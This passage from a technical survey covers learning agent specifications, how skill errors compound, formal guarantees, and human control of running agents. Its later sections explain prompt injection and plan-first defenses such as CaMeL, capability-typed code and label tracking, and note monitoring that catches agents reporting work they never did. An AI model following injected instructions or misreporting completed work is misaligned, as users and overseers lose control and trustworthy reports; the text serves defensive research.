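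In the river task, the two candidates could be `F cleared` and `river → F cleared`, the formula that corresponds to program A. They agree on every map with a river. To separate them, the software would have to show a run on a map with no river in which some gold is left at the end. A user who wants all the gold would reject that run, which would remove `river → F cleared` from the list. The user doesn't have to suspect the ambiguity or know which map would reveal it, because the software finds the example by comparing the formulas.

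Users can also give hints in ordinary language. For example, if the software asks whether something required is missing, the user might answer that every pickup should lead to a delivery. In a test run with a delivery robot, the software needed 16 labelled examples with this hint and 20 without it. Across the experiments, correct hints reduced the number of questions by up to 16%.

Roy and Huang tested the method on 36 target formulas. When the software could compare all the remaining candidates, it found a formula equivalent to the target every time. It began with ten labelled examples and then needed an average of 6.2 more when any sequence of events was possible, or 2.5 more in simulated environments that limited what could happen. It started with as many as 5.1 million candidates.

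The final formula can also go through a separate check on random examples. If it agrees with the user on all P of them, then with confidence 1 − δ its error rate on examples of that kind is at most

ln(1/δ) / P.

If a program is correct on 100 random examples, we can say with 95% confidence that its error rate is below about 3%. It could still make a rare but serious mistake, because the examples might not include a case that triggers it.

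A program simulated the user in all of these experiments, and it always labelled examples correctly. A real person could misread a sequence or change their mind, and one wrong answer would remove the right formula from the list. The software also had the size of the target formula to within one symbol or operator, which it wouldn't have for a new request.

Roy and Huang describe earlier work in which Gavran and colleagues also asked users to judge examples that distinguished between candidate formulas. The earlier method started with an English description and one example, and considered a smaller set of candidates that might not include the right formula.

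In both approaches, the software can ask only about things the formal language can express. If the language has no symbol for noise, the software can never show examples that differ only in how loud the robot was.

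## How far does a readable program predict what the agent will do?

People can read an agent's program correctly and still be wrong about what the agent will do. Someone who understands the river program and can see the whole map can work out the order of the subtasks. But the agent will follow that order only if its perception module answers every query correctly and its policy completes every subtask. The program contains no information about how likely that is.

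### What a subtask's name leaves out

`mine(Gold)` looks self-explanatory because its words are English. The computer scientist Drew McDermott warned against trusting such names in his 1976 essay *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*. Some researchers gave their procedures names like UNDERSTAND, which made it easy to assume the procedures understood something. McDermott suggested using a meaningless name like G0034 instead and seeing whether the researcher could still convince anyone that it understood anything.

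In the Program Guided Agent, the interpreter converts the subtask of mining gold into the numbers [0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0], so the policy never receives the words "mine" and "gold". The policy learned how to respond to these numbers from a reward for finishing whole programs. If Sun and colleagues had named the subtask `G0034` and kept the numbers, the agent would have behaved the same way.

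A reader can learn from a subtask's name what the subtask is for, but not how the agent will do it or what else the agent will change along the way. If the agent picks up iron while looking for gold, a later condition such as `agent[Iron] < 3` could become false. Sometimes the name doesn't match the behaviour, as when Andre and Russell's mail robots learned to use a routine called `Nav` to stand still.

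A better label would include the situations in which a subtask works. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality* (Neary, Samyal and colleagues, 2023) describes each learned skill by its entry conditions, exit conditions and time limit. For `mine(Gold)`, the entry condition could be that the agent can reach some gold without crossing open water, the exit condition that it is carrying one more piece of gold than before, and the time limit 50 steps. A reader still couldn't predict the agent's route, but could test how often it meets the exit condition in time.

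### How small errors add up

With two pieces of gold, the river program needs four perception answers and four subtasks. If each has a 99% chance of going right and errors are independent, the chance that all eight go right is 0.99⁸, or about 92%. If errors are not independent, the chance that at least one goes wrong is still at most 8%, the sum of the eight 1% chances.

The program also needs more answers and subtasks when there is more gold. With n pieces, it needs n + 2 of each:

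| Pieces of gold | Answers and subtasks | Success if errors are independent | Lowest possible success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 92.3% | 92% |
| 10 | 24 | 78.6% | 76% |
| 20 | 44 | 64.3% | 56% |

The program is the same in every row, so its length is a poor guide to how often the agent will fail.

Many of the extra answers come from the `while` condition, and their errors are probably not independent. If the perception module misses a piece of gold in a corner once, it will probably miss it again, because the map has hardly changed. When errors cluster in the same runs, more runs have none, so the success rate can be higher than the figure calculated by assuming independent errors.

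The Program Guided Agent's results allow a rough check. It completed 94.0% of the standard programs and 91.8% of the harder ones. The training programs averaged 4.6 lines, and the standard test programs came from the same random sample, so they should be about as long. The harder programs averaged 9.8 lines. If every line had the same independent chance of failing, the agent would complete

0.94^(9.8 / 4.6) ≈ 0.88,

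or about 88% of the harder programs. It actually failed about a third less often than this predicts.

However, the number of lines in a program is only a rough measure of how many steps the agent carries out. The agent repeats lines inside loops and skips lines in branches it doesn't take, and the harder programs have more branches. Some lines are also more likely to fail than others, since `goto` fails more often than `mine`. Sun and colleagues also counted the subtasks in each program, but they counted a subtask inside a loop only once, so their count misses repeated steps too. The agent may have done better than predicted because errors tend to occur together, or just because the harder programs don't have twice as many steps.

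### Skills that work alone but not in sequence

This arithmetic assumes that a skill is as reliable in the middle of a task as in a separate test. Rui, Zuo and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Diagnosing Semantic Handoff Failures in Agent-Orchestrated Vision-Language-Action Skill Composition*, using the household simulation BEHAVIOR-1K. They trained VLAs on demonstrations of single skills, such as moving to an object or opening a door, and tested the same VLAs in two ways.

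In the first test, each skill started from a saved moment in a human demonstration, just before the person began that skill. A vision-language model judged whether the skill succeeded, and people reviewed its decisions.

| Skill | Successes |
|---|---|
| Move to an object | 27 of 35 |
| Pick up | 28 of 29 |
| Place in a container | 11 of 13 |
| Place on a surface | 6 of 6 |
| Open a door | 7 of 7 |
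| Close a door | 4 of 6 |
| Turn on a switch | 7 of 8 |

In the second test, a planning agent combined the skills to do ten whole tasks, such as making microwave popcorn. Each skill started from wherever the previous one had left the robot. The vision-language model checked the camera images every 200 simulation steps, and the agent could retry a skill or change the plan. Over 30 runs, the robot completed an average of 19.5% of the steps in the reference plans. In the one round that Rui and colleagues analysed in detail, it finished only one of the ten tasks, turning on a radio.

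Some of this is because the risk of failure compounds over the steps of a plan. The skills in the table succeeded 90 times out of 104, or 86.5%. At that rate for every step, with no retries, a robot would complete an average of 44% of a 12-step plan before its first failure. On the three tasks with 12-step plans, the robot completed 22.2%, 8.3% and 0%. The estimate is crude because the tasks don't use all the skills equally, but the gap suggests that the skills were much less reliable in sequence.

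One reason a readable program may not predict what the agent will do is what Rui and colleagues call a semantic handoff failure, in which a skill completes its own task but leaves the robot in a state where the next skill can't start. For example, the robot might move towards a can and stop where it can see the can but not reach it. Someone reading `move_to(can)` followed by `pick_up_from(can)` would still see two sensible steps in the right order. Similarly, opening a door might move the next object out of view.

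Rui and colleagues tried a stricter rule for when a movement counts as finished. Under the original rule, the robot only had to reach the right area, and it completed none of the ten tasks. When the target had to be within arm's reach, the robot tried more often to get closer and completed one task, turning on the radio. But it attempted each task only once under each rule, so the extra success could be due to chance.

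Handoff problems in this narrow sense, where the robot stopped somewhere the next skill couldn't start, accounted for 35 of the 130 failed skill attempts under the stricter rule, according to the vision-language model's explanations. Another 37 came from not finding the right object, and 58 from failures in gripping, pressing or placing. Rui and colleagues argue that all three kinds come from unfamiliar starting states, because the same skills usually worked from the saved moments. Two of the researchers checked a sample of the model's decisions and agreed that 20 of 21 reported failures were real, but they did not check the causes.

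The Program Guided Agent may have avoided much of this problem because its policy practised subtasks inside whole programs, so it often had to start one subtask where the previous one had ended. Rui and colleagues also recommend training on the states that skills actually leave behind. They propose, but have not yet tested, making the check depend on the next skill, so that a movement before `open_door` would count as finished only when the handle is within reach.

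### Do programmatic policies cope better with new conditions?

A programmatic policy has no hidden subtasks, because its code specifies every action. Trivedi and colleagues argue that such policies also generalise better to conditions unlike those in training. They tested this with LEAPS, their system for finding programs that control Karel, the grid robot. They took programs that LEAPS had found on 8×8 or 12×12 grids and ran them on 100×100 grids.

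On two tasks, climbing a staircase and escaping a maze, the programs kept the full reward of 1.00 on larger grids while neural networks scored almost nothing. Not all of those low scores show a failure to generalise. One network took in the whole grid, so it couldn't run on a larger one. Trivedi and colleagues retrained it from scratch at the new size, so its score of 0 shows only that it failed to learn on a large grid. Another network received the same local information as the programs, such as whether the square ahead is clear, and could run on any grid. Its score fell from 1.00 to 0.04 in the maze, but it had scored only 0.13 on the small staircase, so its low score on the larger staircase is weak evidence that it failed to generalise.

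Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, revisited this experiment and those of three other papers. They suspected the networks had failed because of how researchers had set them up. For Karel, they replaced the network that used local information with a simpler one. They added the agent's last action to the new network's input because the squares around the agent can look the same whether it is going up or down the stairs.

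The table shows the average reward on the small grid and then on the large one:

| Task | LEAPS program | Original network with local information | Rajabpour and colleagues' network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climb a staircase | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.13 → 0.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Escape a maze | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 0.04 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| TopOff | 0.81 → 0.21 | 0.63 → 0.15 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| FourCorner | 0.45 → 0.45 | 0.36 → 0.37 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
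| Harvester | 0.45 → 0.00 | 0.32 → 0.02 | 0.59 → 0.04 |

The new network matched or beat the programs on every task, although both failed at Harvester on the large grid.

The programs' one remaining advantage was that a careful reader could have predicted some of their failures. For TopOff, LEAPS found a program that tops up markers three times, because the small grid had about three markers to top up on average. Its Harvester program was a list of actions with no loops. Anyone who knew that the grid would be much larger could have seen that both programs would stop too soon. They would probably have had to run a neural network to discover the same problem.

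Rajabpour and colleagues' second example was a car-racing simulator called TORCS. Earlier researchers had found that programs could drive on new tracks while networks crashed. But the networks had also driven faster in training, completing a lap of one track in 54 seconds compared with 1 minute 1 second for the programs. Rajabpour and colleagues thought that the programs might have coped with sharper turns simply because they drove more slowly. They changed the networks' reward to

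βv cos θ − |v sin θ| − v|d|,

where v is the car's speed, θ is the angle between the car and the track, and d is its distance from the centre line. The original reward used β = 1. Setting β to 0.5 gives less credit for speed along the track, so the network learns to drive more cautiously.

This worked, but not reliably. Only 13 of 30 networks learned to complete the first training track. Of those, 76% could also complete one new track and 69% another. Only 4 of 15 networks learned to complete a harder training track, and all four could also complete both of its test tracks. All three original programs had completed the new tracks.

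Both the programs and the networks did worse at parking. The car had to get out of a space between two parked cars, and the test spaces were tighter than those in training. Networks succeeded from 86% of starting positions in training but only 18% in the test. Programs succeeded from 26% in training and 16% in the test. Two of the 30 programs succeeded from all 100 test positions, and none of the 15 networks did. The programs' success rate fell less in the tighter spaces, but most of them had not learned to park well even in training.

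These results suggest that much of the programs' apparent advantage came from what the agent observed and how cautiously it behaved. A program that can check only the squares around the agent cannot depend on the size of the grid, and a network given the same information can have the same limit.

Some tasks may favour programs. Rajabpour and colleagues made a maze with so few walls that an agent can't follow one to the exit and has to remember where it has been. They used a language model to write and improve Python programs, and after 21 rounds it produced breadth-first search, a standard algorithm that explores squares in order of their distance from the start. The program scored 1.00 on both the 20×20 training maps and 100×100 maps, while a network with memory averaged about 0.1 on both. However, the algorithm assumes that the agent can jump between distant squares, which a walking robot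 can't do. The result also comes from a single run, and the language model had probably seen the algorithm in its training data.

### What can be proved

Tests cover only the situations that someone tries. If every part of a policy is explicit, software can sometimes prove that a property holds in all situations of a certain kind. The pole-balancing program from the previous section gives a simple example. It pushes the cart right whenever this sum is zero or less:

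−0.16 − 0.31·f0 − 2.1·f1 − 6.6·f2 − 2.3·f3.

Suppose the pole's angle, f2, is at least 0.1, the cart's position, f0, is between −1 and 1, and the two speeds, f1 and f3, are between −0.1 and 0.1. The sum is then at most −0.16 + 0.31 + 0.21 − 0.66 + 0.23 = −0.07. This is below zero, so the program pushes right in all these situations, including untested ones. A proof that the pole never falls would also need the equations for how the cart and pole move.

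Software can check a decision tree in a similar way, one path at a time. A method called VIPER produces trees for this purpose by training them to imitate a neural network. Trivedi and colleagues note that existing algorithms can verify properties of such trees, including stability and safety. But a proof about the tree doesn't apply to the network it imitates, so it covers the agent's behavior only if the tree controls the agent. Using the tree instead of the network can reduce performance. On the small Karel staircase, VIPER's trees averaged 0.02, partly because a tree can't represent a loop.

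We can also prove some things about the river program. If the perception module detects a river, the policy can't receive `mine(Gold)` until `build_bridge()` has ended. This is true however badly the two networks perform, because fixed code controls the order. But the agent could still mine gold on the near bank while it is supposed to be looking for wood, because that depends on the policy.

For learned parts, Neary and colleagues prove a conditional guarantee. Suppose a plan runs k skills in a fixed order, and skill i succeeds with probability at least pᵢ from every one of its entry conditions. Then

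P(the whole task succeeds) ≥ p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ.

Four subtasks that each succeed with 99% probability therefore guarantee at least a 96.1% chance of completing the whole task. Unlike the earlier calculation, this doesn't assume that errors are independent, because each probability has to hold from every allowed starting state, however the earlier skills brought the agent there.

The guarantee holds only if each skill can start from every state in which the previous one can successfully end. Rui and colleagues' robot, for example, could end its movements in places from which its other skills didn't work. The theorem also assumes that the agent can reliably detect when a skill has finished, so it doesn't cover agents whose perception module gives wrong answers.

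Neary and colleagues can also work backwards from a required success rate. For example, if a task has four equally reliable subtasks, each must succeed at least 98.7% of the time for the whole task to succeed 95% of the time. Their software calculates these targets and can train whichever skill is furthest below its target. If a skill uses up its training budget without reaching the target, the software recalculates the targets and may choose a different route. In one experiment, the software reused trained skills in a new environment and correctly predicted, before the agent took any steps there, that they would meet the requirement.

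In practice, the probabilities come from trial runs. By the formula in the previous section, 300 runs without a failure would give 95% confidence that a skill fails less than 1% of the time. That bound applies to starting states like those in the trials, but the theorem requires the probability from the worst starting state. A skill that nearly always works could still fail every time from one unusual starting state.

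Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees*, replace the trial runs with a proof. For each skill, their method trains a neural network along with a function V that gives every position a score. The score has to meet three conditions:

- It is at most 1 wherever the skill can start.
- It is at least λ anywhere unsafe, such as inside a wall, where λ is greater than 1.
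- From any position with a score of λ or less, it falls on average at every step until the agent reaches the target.

To hit a wall, the agent's score would have to climb from 1 or less to λ, even though it tends to fall. An earlier result shows that the chance of this is at most 1/λ, so λ = 10 guarantees 90% success. Žikelić and colleagues improve the guarantee to

1 − γᴺ/λ,

where γ is the factor by which the score shrinks on average at each step, and N is the smallest number of steps in which the agent could possibly reach a wall. With λ = 10, γ = 0.99 and N = 20, the guarantee rises to 91.8%.

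Žikelić and colleagues tested their method on a simulated agent that crosses a square of nine rooms while random noise disturbs its movements. With a single network trained for the whole journey, the agent sometimes hit a wall, and the method couldn't prove any guarantee for that network. When they divided the journey into moves between rooms, the method verified many of the moves and found a complete route made of three of them.

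The guarantees were low, however. The proven minimum probability of success was 75.1% for moving from the first room to the one beside it and 71.4% for the next move in the same direction, which gives only 53.6% for both moves together. The agent may do much better than its guarantee, and it never touched a wall in the sample runs that Žikelić and colleagues show for the complete route.

The method also needs an exact equation for how the environment responds to every action, including any randomness in the response. In the nine rooms, the agent is a point on a flat surface, and the equation fits on one line. For a robot picking up a strawberry, the equation would have to describe how the fruit squashes and slips and, if the policy worked from camera images, what the cameras would show.

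## What control does a program give people once the agent is running?

Trial runs and proofs help people decide whether to start an agent. People may also want to step in while it works or check afterwards what it did. The table lists five points at which a person or a rule can act on the river program. At each point, it compares the program with an agent that has no program and chooses every step based on the conversation so far.

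| Point of control | Agent running the river program | Agent choosing each step afresh |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before it starts | A person can see that it may build a bridge, and refuse | A person can approve the request, but the steps don't exist yet |
| Permission for each call | A rule can depend on the current line, such as allowing `mine(Wood)` only under the `if` | A rule can allow or block `mine(Wood)`, but there is no current line |
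| Pause between subtasks | The interpreter keeps its place and continues from there | The agent can stop, but nothing fixes what it will do when it resumes |
| Edit to the remaining steps | Replacing the `while` with `loop(1)` limits the agent to one piece of gold | A person can send a new message, which the model has to interpret |
| Record afterwards | Software can compare the agent's actions with the program | The record shows what the agent did, with no program to compare it with |

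An edit can break a program as well as correct it. If someone deletes `build_bridge()` during a pause, the next subtask will still send the agent to gold it can't reach.

Permission checks depend least on having a program. *Sapien* (2026) describes software that writes a staged policy for each task and blocks calls that don't fit it. The agent still chooses its own steps. On 97 tasks, agents completed one to five fewer with these policies than without them. The policies often interfered because the software wrote them without access to the agent's data, relying on wrong assumptions about the data or the order of work.

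*AgentKernel* (2026) describes software that lists the files and network addresses each tool may use before it runs, and pauses a tool that goes outside them. The software also records every call and compares the record with the agent's stated plan. The comparison shows steps that are missing, extra or out of order, and actions that the model reported but never carried out. Even when the record matches the plan, the agent may still have reported work as complete when it wasn't.

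### Writing the program before reading anything else

These controls now matter most for language-model agents that handle email, files and websites. Most of these agents work step by step in a loop, and the results they read often include text that other people wrote. A model may follow instructions in that text as if they came from the user, a problem known as prompt injection.

Some agents avoid this by having a model write the whole program from the user's request before the agent opens any message, file or web page. Fixed code then runs the program. Outside text can supply values, such as a date or a price, that may affect which branch runs, but it can't add a step.

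*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) uses this idea to define a secure agent, by comparing the real agent with an imaginary reference agent that runs the plan unchanged. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) gives the example of a plan with a single payment line that is never repeated. The reference agent pays at most once, so a real agent that pays twice must have departed from the plan. The paper also describes a "fence", which removes any tool that outside text might trigger, and does so before the agent first reads such text. A stricter version restores the tools only in a new session.

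### How CaMeL handles a reminder email

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced a plan-first system called CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), and many later systems build on it or compare themselves with it. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a request to find Bob's address in the user's last email and remind him about tomorrow's meeting. With simpler names, the program looks like this:

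```
message = get_last_email()
address = extract(message, "Bob's address", EmailAddress)
send_email(to=address, subject="Tomorrow",
           body="A reminder about our meeting")
```

A planning model writes these lines in a restricted form of Python. It receives the user's request but never the email, so nothing in the email can change the program.

A separate model carries out `extract`. It reads the email and returns Bob's address, but it can't call any tools. Its answer must also have the form of an email address, so it can't pass a paragraph of text to the next line.

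The interpreter runs the program and keeps track of where each value came from:

| Value | Source | Trusted? |
|---|---|---|
| `message` | an email that someone else may have written | no |
| `address` | taken from `message` | no |
| `subject` and `body` | written by the planning model from the user's request | yes |

The interpreter also checks a rule before every call. In this example, the rules always let the agent read the last email, but let it send email only to a trusted recipient. The reminder goes out if Bob's address is on the user's list of known addresses. Otherwise, the interpreter can ask the user to approve the message.

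Willison proposed separating the planning model from the reading model in 2023. Debenedetti and colleagues pointed out that the reading model could still return the wrong address, and the program would send the message to the wrong person. If the interpreter tracks the source of each value, it can detect that the address needs checking.

The tracking has to continue when a model rewrites the text. In *SPA* (2026), a similar system that works across several requests, anything the reading model produces keeps the restrictions of the text it read, so a summary of an untrusted email is still untrusted.

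### What the protection costs

In *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran CaMeL on 16 simulated banking tasks from AgentDojo, a standard set of tests for agents that read outside text. For each model, they ran every task three times with CaMeL's rule checks on and three times with them off. Without the checks, CaMeL completed 66.7% of tasks with GPT-5.2 and 70.8% with MiMo-v2.5. With the checks, it completed 37.5% with either model.

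The version without checks still kept the planning and reading models separate, so the difference reflects performance lost to the rules, not to planning first. The estimates are also rough because there were few tasks. The 95% confidence interval around 37.5% runs from about 11% to 64%.

Other tests of CaMeL give very different figures. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces results from the CaMeL paper in four areas of AgentDojo. With o4-mini-high, protected CaMeL completed between 62.5% of tasks (banking) and 81.4% (office work). It completed 74.3% of travel tasks with this model but only 1.4% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that an adapted version of CaMeL completed 29 of 97 ordinary AgentDojo tasks, while SecureClaw, which keeps the step-by-step loop, completed 59.

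The choice of rules can also affect how many tasks agents complete. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) used the same software to enforce two sets of rules on AgentDojo tasks. Agents completed 62.5% of tasks under rules about where data came from, and 33.2% under another system's information-flow rules. They completed 83.7% when the only safeguard was to repeat the user's request after each batch of results.

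In return, CaMeL gave strong protection. In the SecureClaw comparison, no attempt to redirect it succeeded in 629 runs. Garby and colleagues' analysis suggests a fixed program provides much of this protection without any tracking. They looked at 144 combinations of a user's task and an unwanted instruction in outside text. In 97 of them, a normal program for the task would not contain the calls that the instruction needed.

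### Compiling web tasks

Planning first is harder on websites because the effect of a basic action depends on the page. `send_email` always sends an email, but a click at the same point on the screen could open a product page, buy the product or delete it.

Piet, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm*, propose giving agents a set of named operations for each website, with known inputs and effects. The agent would compile the user's request into a program that uses these operations, then execute it. One of their examples is a request to add the best noise-cancelling headphones under $200 to a shopping cart. A program for it could be:

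```
products = search("noise cancelling headphones")
affordable = [p for p in products if p.price < 200]
best = highest_rated(affordable)
add_to_cart(best)
```

This program runs without a language model, so there is no model for text in a product review to manipulate. A user who reads the code can also see that it treats "best" as "highest rated", which may or may not be what they meant.

To find out how many tasks could work this way, six annotators examined all 860 tasks in WebArena, a set of simulated websites that includes a shop, a forum and a map. They judged that 699 (81%) needed no language model at runtime. The other 161 needed one to interpret text, for example to decide whether a review was negative, but their steps could still be set in advance.

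Piet and colleagues did not run an agent on these tasks, and the annotators assumed that every website offered a complete set of operations. Real websites often lack some of them. The existing programming interface for WebArena's forum supports only 33% of the forum's 129 tasks. Developers can write the missing operations themselves, but someone has to check that each one does only what its description states and update it when the site changes.

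The agent in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) still works through the ordinary screen. Without seeing that screen, a planning model writes a full program that includes branches for things that might appear, such as a cookie notice. During the run, a separate model looks at the screen, finds buttons and answers questions that determine which branch the program takes.

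These programs are far longer than CaMeL's AgentDojo programs:

| Average per program | AgentDojo | Computer screens |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 52 | 213 |
| Calls | 5 | 41 |
| Branches | 4 | 40 |

Foerster and colleagues tested the system on 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed when it could look at the screen before every action. The plan-first system completed 31 of them (28%) on its first attempt, and 62 (57%) in at least one of five attempts. The higher figure would help a user only if something could pick out the successful attempt. The comparison is slightly unfair to the plan-first system, since Claude might not have completed all 109 tasks on a second run.

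### Checking permissions before code runs

Odersky and colleagues built TACIT, a system that lets the agent keep choosing its next step after reading results but restricts the code it can run at each step. The agent writes short pieces of code in the programming language Scala, and a compiler checks each piece before any of it runs. CaMeL, by contrast, checks calls during the run, so it may stop a program after some calls have taken effect.

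In TACIT, a permission is a value in the program, called a capability. For example, `out` could be permission to write to one particular file. The compiler tracks which capabilities each function uses and includes them in the function's type, which describes what goes in and what comes out:

| Type | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `String -> Int` | turns text into a number and uses no capabilities |
| `String ->{out} Unit` | takes text, may use `out`, and returns nothing |

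Private data arrives in a wrapper called `Classified`. The agent can process it only with functions that use no capabilities. If `contract` is a private document, the compiler treats these two lines differently:

```
contract.map(text => text.length)       // accepted
contract.map(text => out.write(text))   // rejected
```

The first line counts the characters, and the result stays in the wrapper. If the agent prints it, the user sees the number but the agent sees only asterisks. The second line would copy the document into an ordinary file, so the compiler rejects it. An agent may also receive access to a folder for only one block of code, and the compiler rejects any attempt to keep that access for later.

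With the wrapper, the agent's output contained no private data in any of 131 trials with each of two models, though many trials included attempts to extract it. Without the wrapper, private data appeared in the output in 1.5% of trials with one model and 8.4% with the other.

Agents writing code under these restrictions performed about as well as agents using ordinary tool calls. Across three models and two kinds of customer-service task, agents using TACIT scored 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher. On software repairs, one model scored 41.7% with TACIT and 43.3% without it. TACIT did worse than CaMeL on some AgentDojo tasks. With o4-mini-high, TACIT completed 52.9% of the office tasks, compared with CaMeL's 81.4%.

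The compiler checks only whether the code stays within its permissions. A permitted action can still be the wrong one, and if the agent starts an outside program, the compiler can't check what that program does.

### Proving that the tracking works

Tracking where values came from is easy to get slightly wrong. Suppose that a user's calendar is private and a program contains these lines:

```
status = "free"
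if has_meetings(calendar):
    status = "busy"
```

`status` reveals something about the calendar, so it should be private too. But Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL updates a variable's label only in the branch that runs. If the user has no meetings, the last line never runs, and `status` keeps its public label even though "free" reveals that the calendar is empty.

They designed a small formal language called LLMbda to rule out mistakes like this. Every value has a label that shows whether it is untrusted, secret, both or neither. A value made from several others takes on all of their labels. The result of an `if` also takes on the label of its condition, whichever branch runs. In LLMbda, `status` would therefore be secret in both cases.

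Garby and colleagues proved that this labelling works for every program in the language, including programs that prompt a model for new code and then run it. They verified the proofs using Lean, a proof-checking system. Under the central theorem, an observer who can see only values with certain labels should not be able to tell two runs apart by their results if the runs' inputs differ only in ways hidden from that observer.

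Language models give varying answers, so the theorem compares probabilities. Let μ and ν be the probabilities of each visible result in the two cases. The theorem implies that

Δ(μ, ν) ≤ (d(μ) + d(ν)) / 2,

where Δ measures how far apart the probabilities are, from 0 to 1, and d is the chance that a run never finishes, for example because a check stops it. If both runs always finish, the probabilities must be identical. If each fails to finish 4% of the time, they can differ by at most 0.04. This gap exists because a secret may still affect whether a program finishes.

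The proofs apply to the interpreter that runs the agent and calls the language model. They assume the developer has labelled the data sources correctly and put checks on the sensitive tools.

Strict labels would block some useful tasks, such as paying a bill described in a file. LLMbda therefore has an instruction, `endorse`, that marks an untrusted value as trusted. If an agent sorts emails into four categories and endorses only the category, outside text can influence which of the four the agent picks, at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits of information. Garby and colleagues also proved that endorsing a value can't make secret data public.

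The test agent, Randori, writes a program and tries it on artificial data, where it can fix errors without touching a real account. It then runs the program on a simulated bank. With all label checks on, Randori completed 75% of the banking tasks using GPT-5.2 and 64.6% using MiMo-v2.5, about the same as CaMeL without its rule checks. When Randori couldn't use `endorse`, its score with MiMo-v2.5 fell to 54.2%.

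### What a fixed program leaves open

Outside text can still give a program a wrong value. If the reading model picks out the address of one of the user's other contacts instead of Bob's, the interpreter will find it on the list of known addresses and send the reminder there. The program can also take the wrong branch if the model that looks at the screen describes it incorrectly.

Unwanted instructions succeeded in two of Randori's 1,296 test runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to make a payment described in a file, and the file contained a false request. Garby and colleagues think labels can't prevent this, because the agent would have to judge whether the request was genuine.

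A program can also be fixed in advance but so general that it gives people little control over what the agent does. When Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL without its rule checks, one task was to follow the instructions in a file. The planning model wrote a loop that could call any of the tools, so the file's contents determined the steps even though the program never changed.

For some requests, the steps can only be decided while the agent is running. Piet and colleagues give the example of asking an agent to read the user's emails and complete every action item in them. Nobody can list those steps before reading the emails. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Willison, 2025) describes designs that deliberately give up such open-ended tasks in return for security.

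Small surprises can also stop a fixed program. If a user asks for "furnture", the program may search for exactly that word, find nothing and end, while a step-by-step agent would probably notice the misspelling and search again. Ge and colleagues found a similar problem with robots when their agents had to write the whole program in advance.

Piet and colleagues suggest three responses when a program has no branch for a failure. The agent can stop and report the error. It can write a new program using only trusted information, such as an error code and the user's explanation. Or, if the user agrees, it can continue step by step with fewer permissions, for example by reading pages but not changing anything. Switching to an ordinary step-by-step agent without asking would let outside text influence the steps again.

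Approving a program gives people control only if they understand what they are approving. Many people could follow the three-line reminder program with a little help, but few could check 213 lines with 40 branches. Siu and colleagues' participants often misjudged much shorter sets of rules. Someone also has to write the rules that the interpreter enforces. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, finds such rules hard to think through and is nervous about leaving them to ordinary users.

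Asking for approval more often doesn't necessarily help. Willison and Odersky et al. both warn that people who receive constant requests may start approving them without reading them, although neither measures how often this happens. The user can at least answer CaMeL's question about an unknown address without reading any code, because they only need to know whether the address is Bob's.
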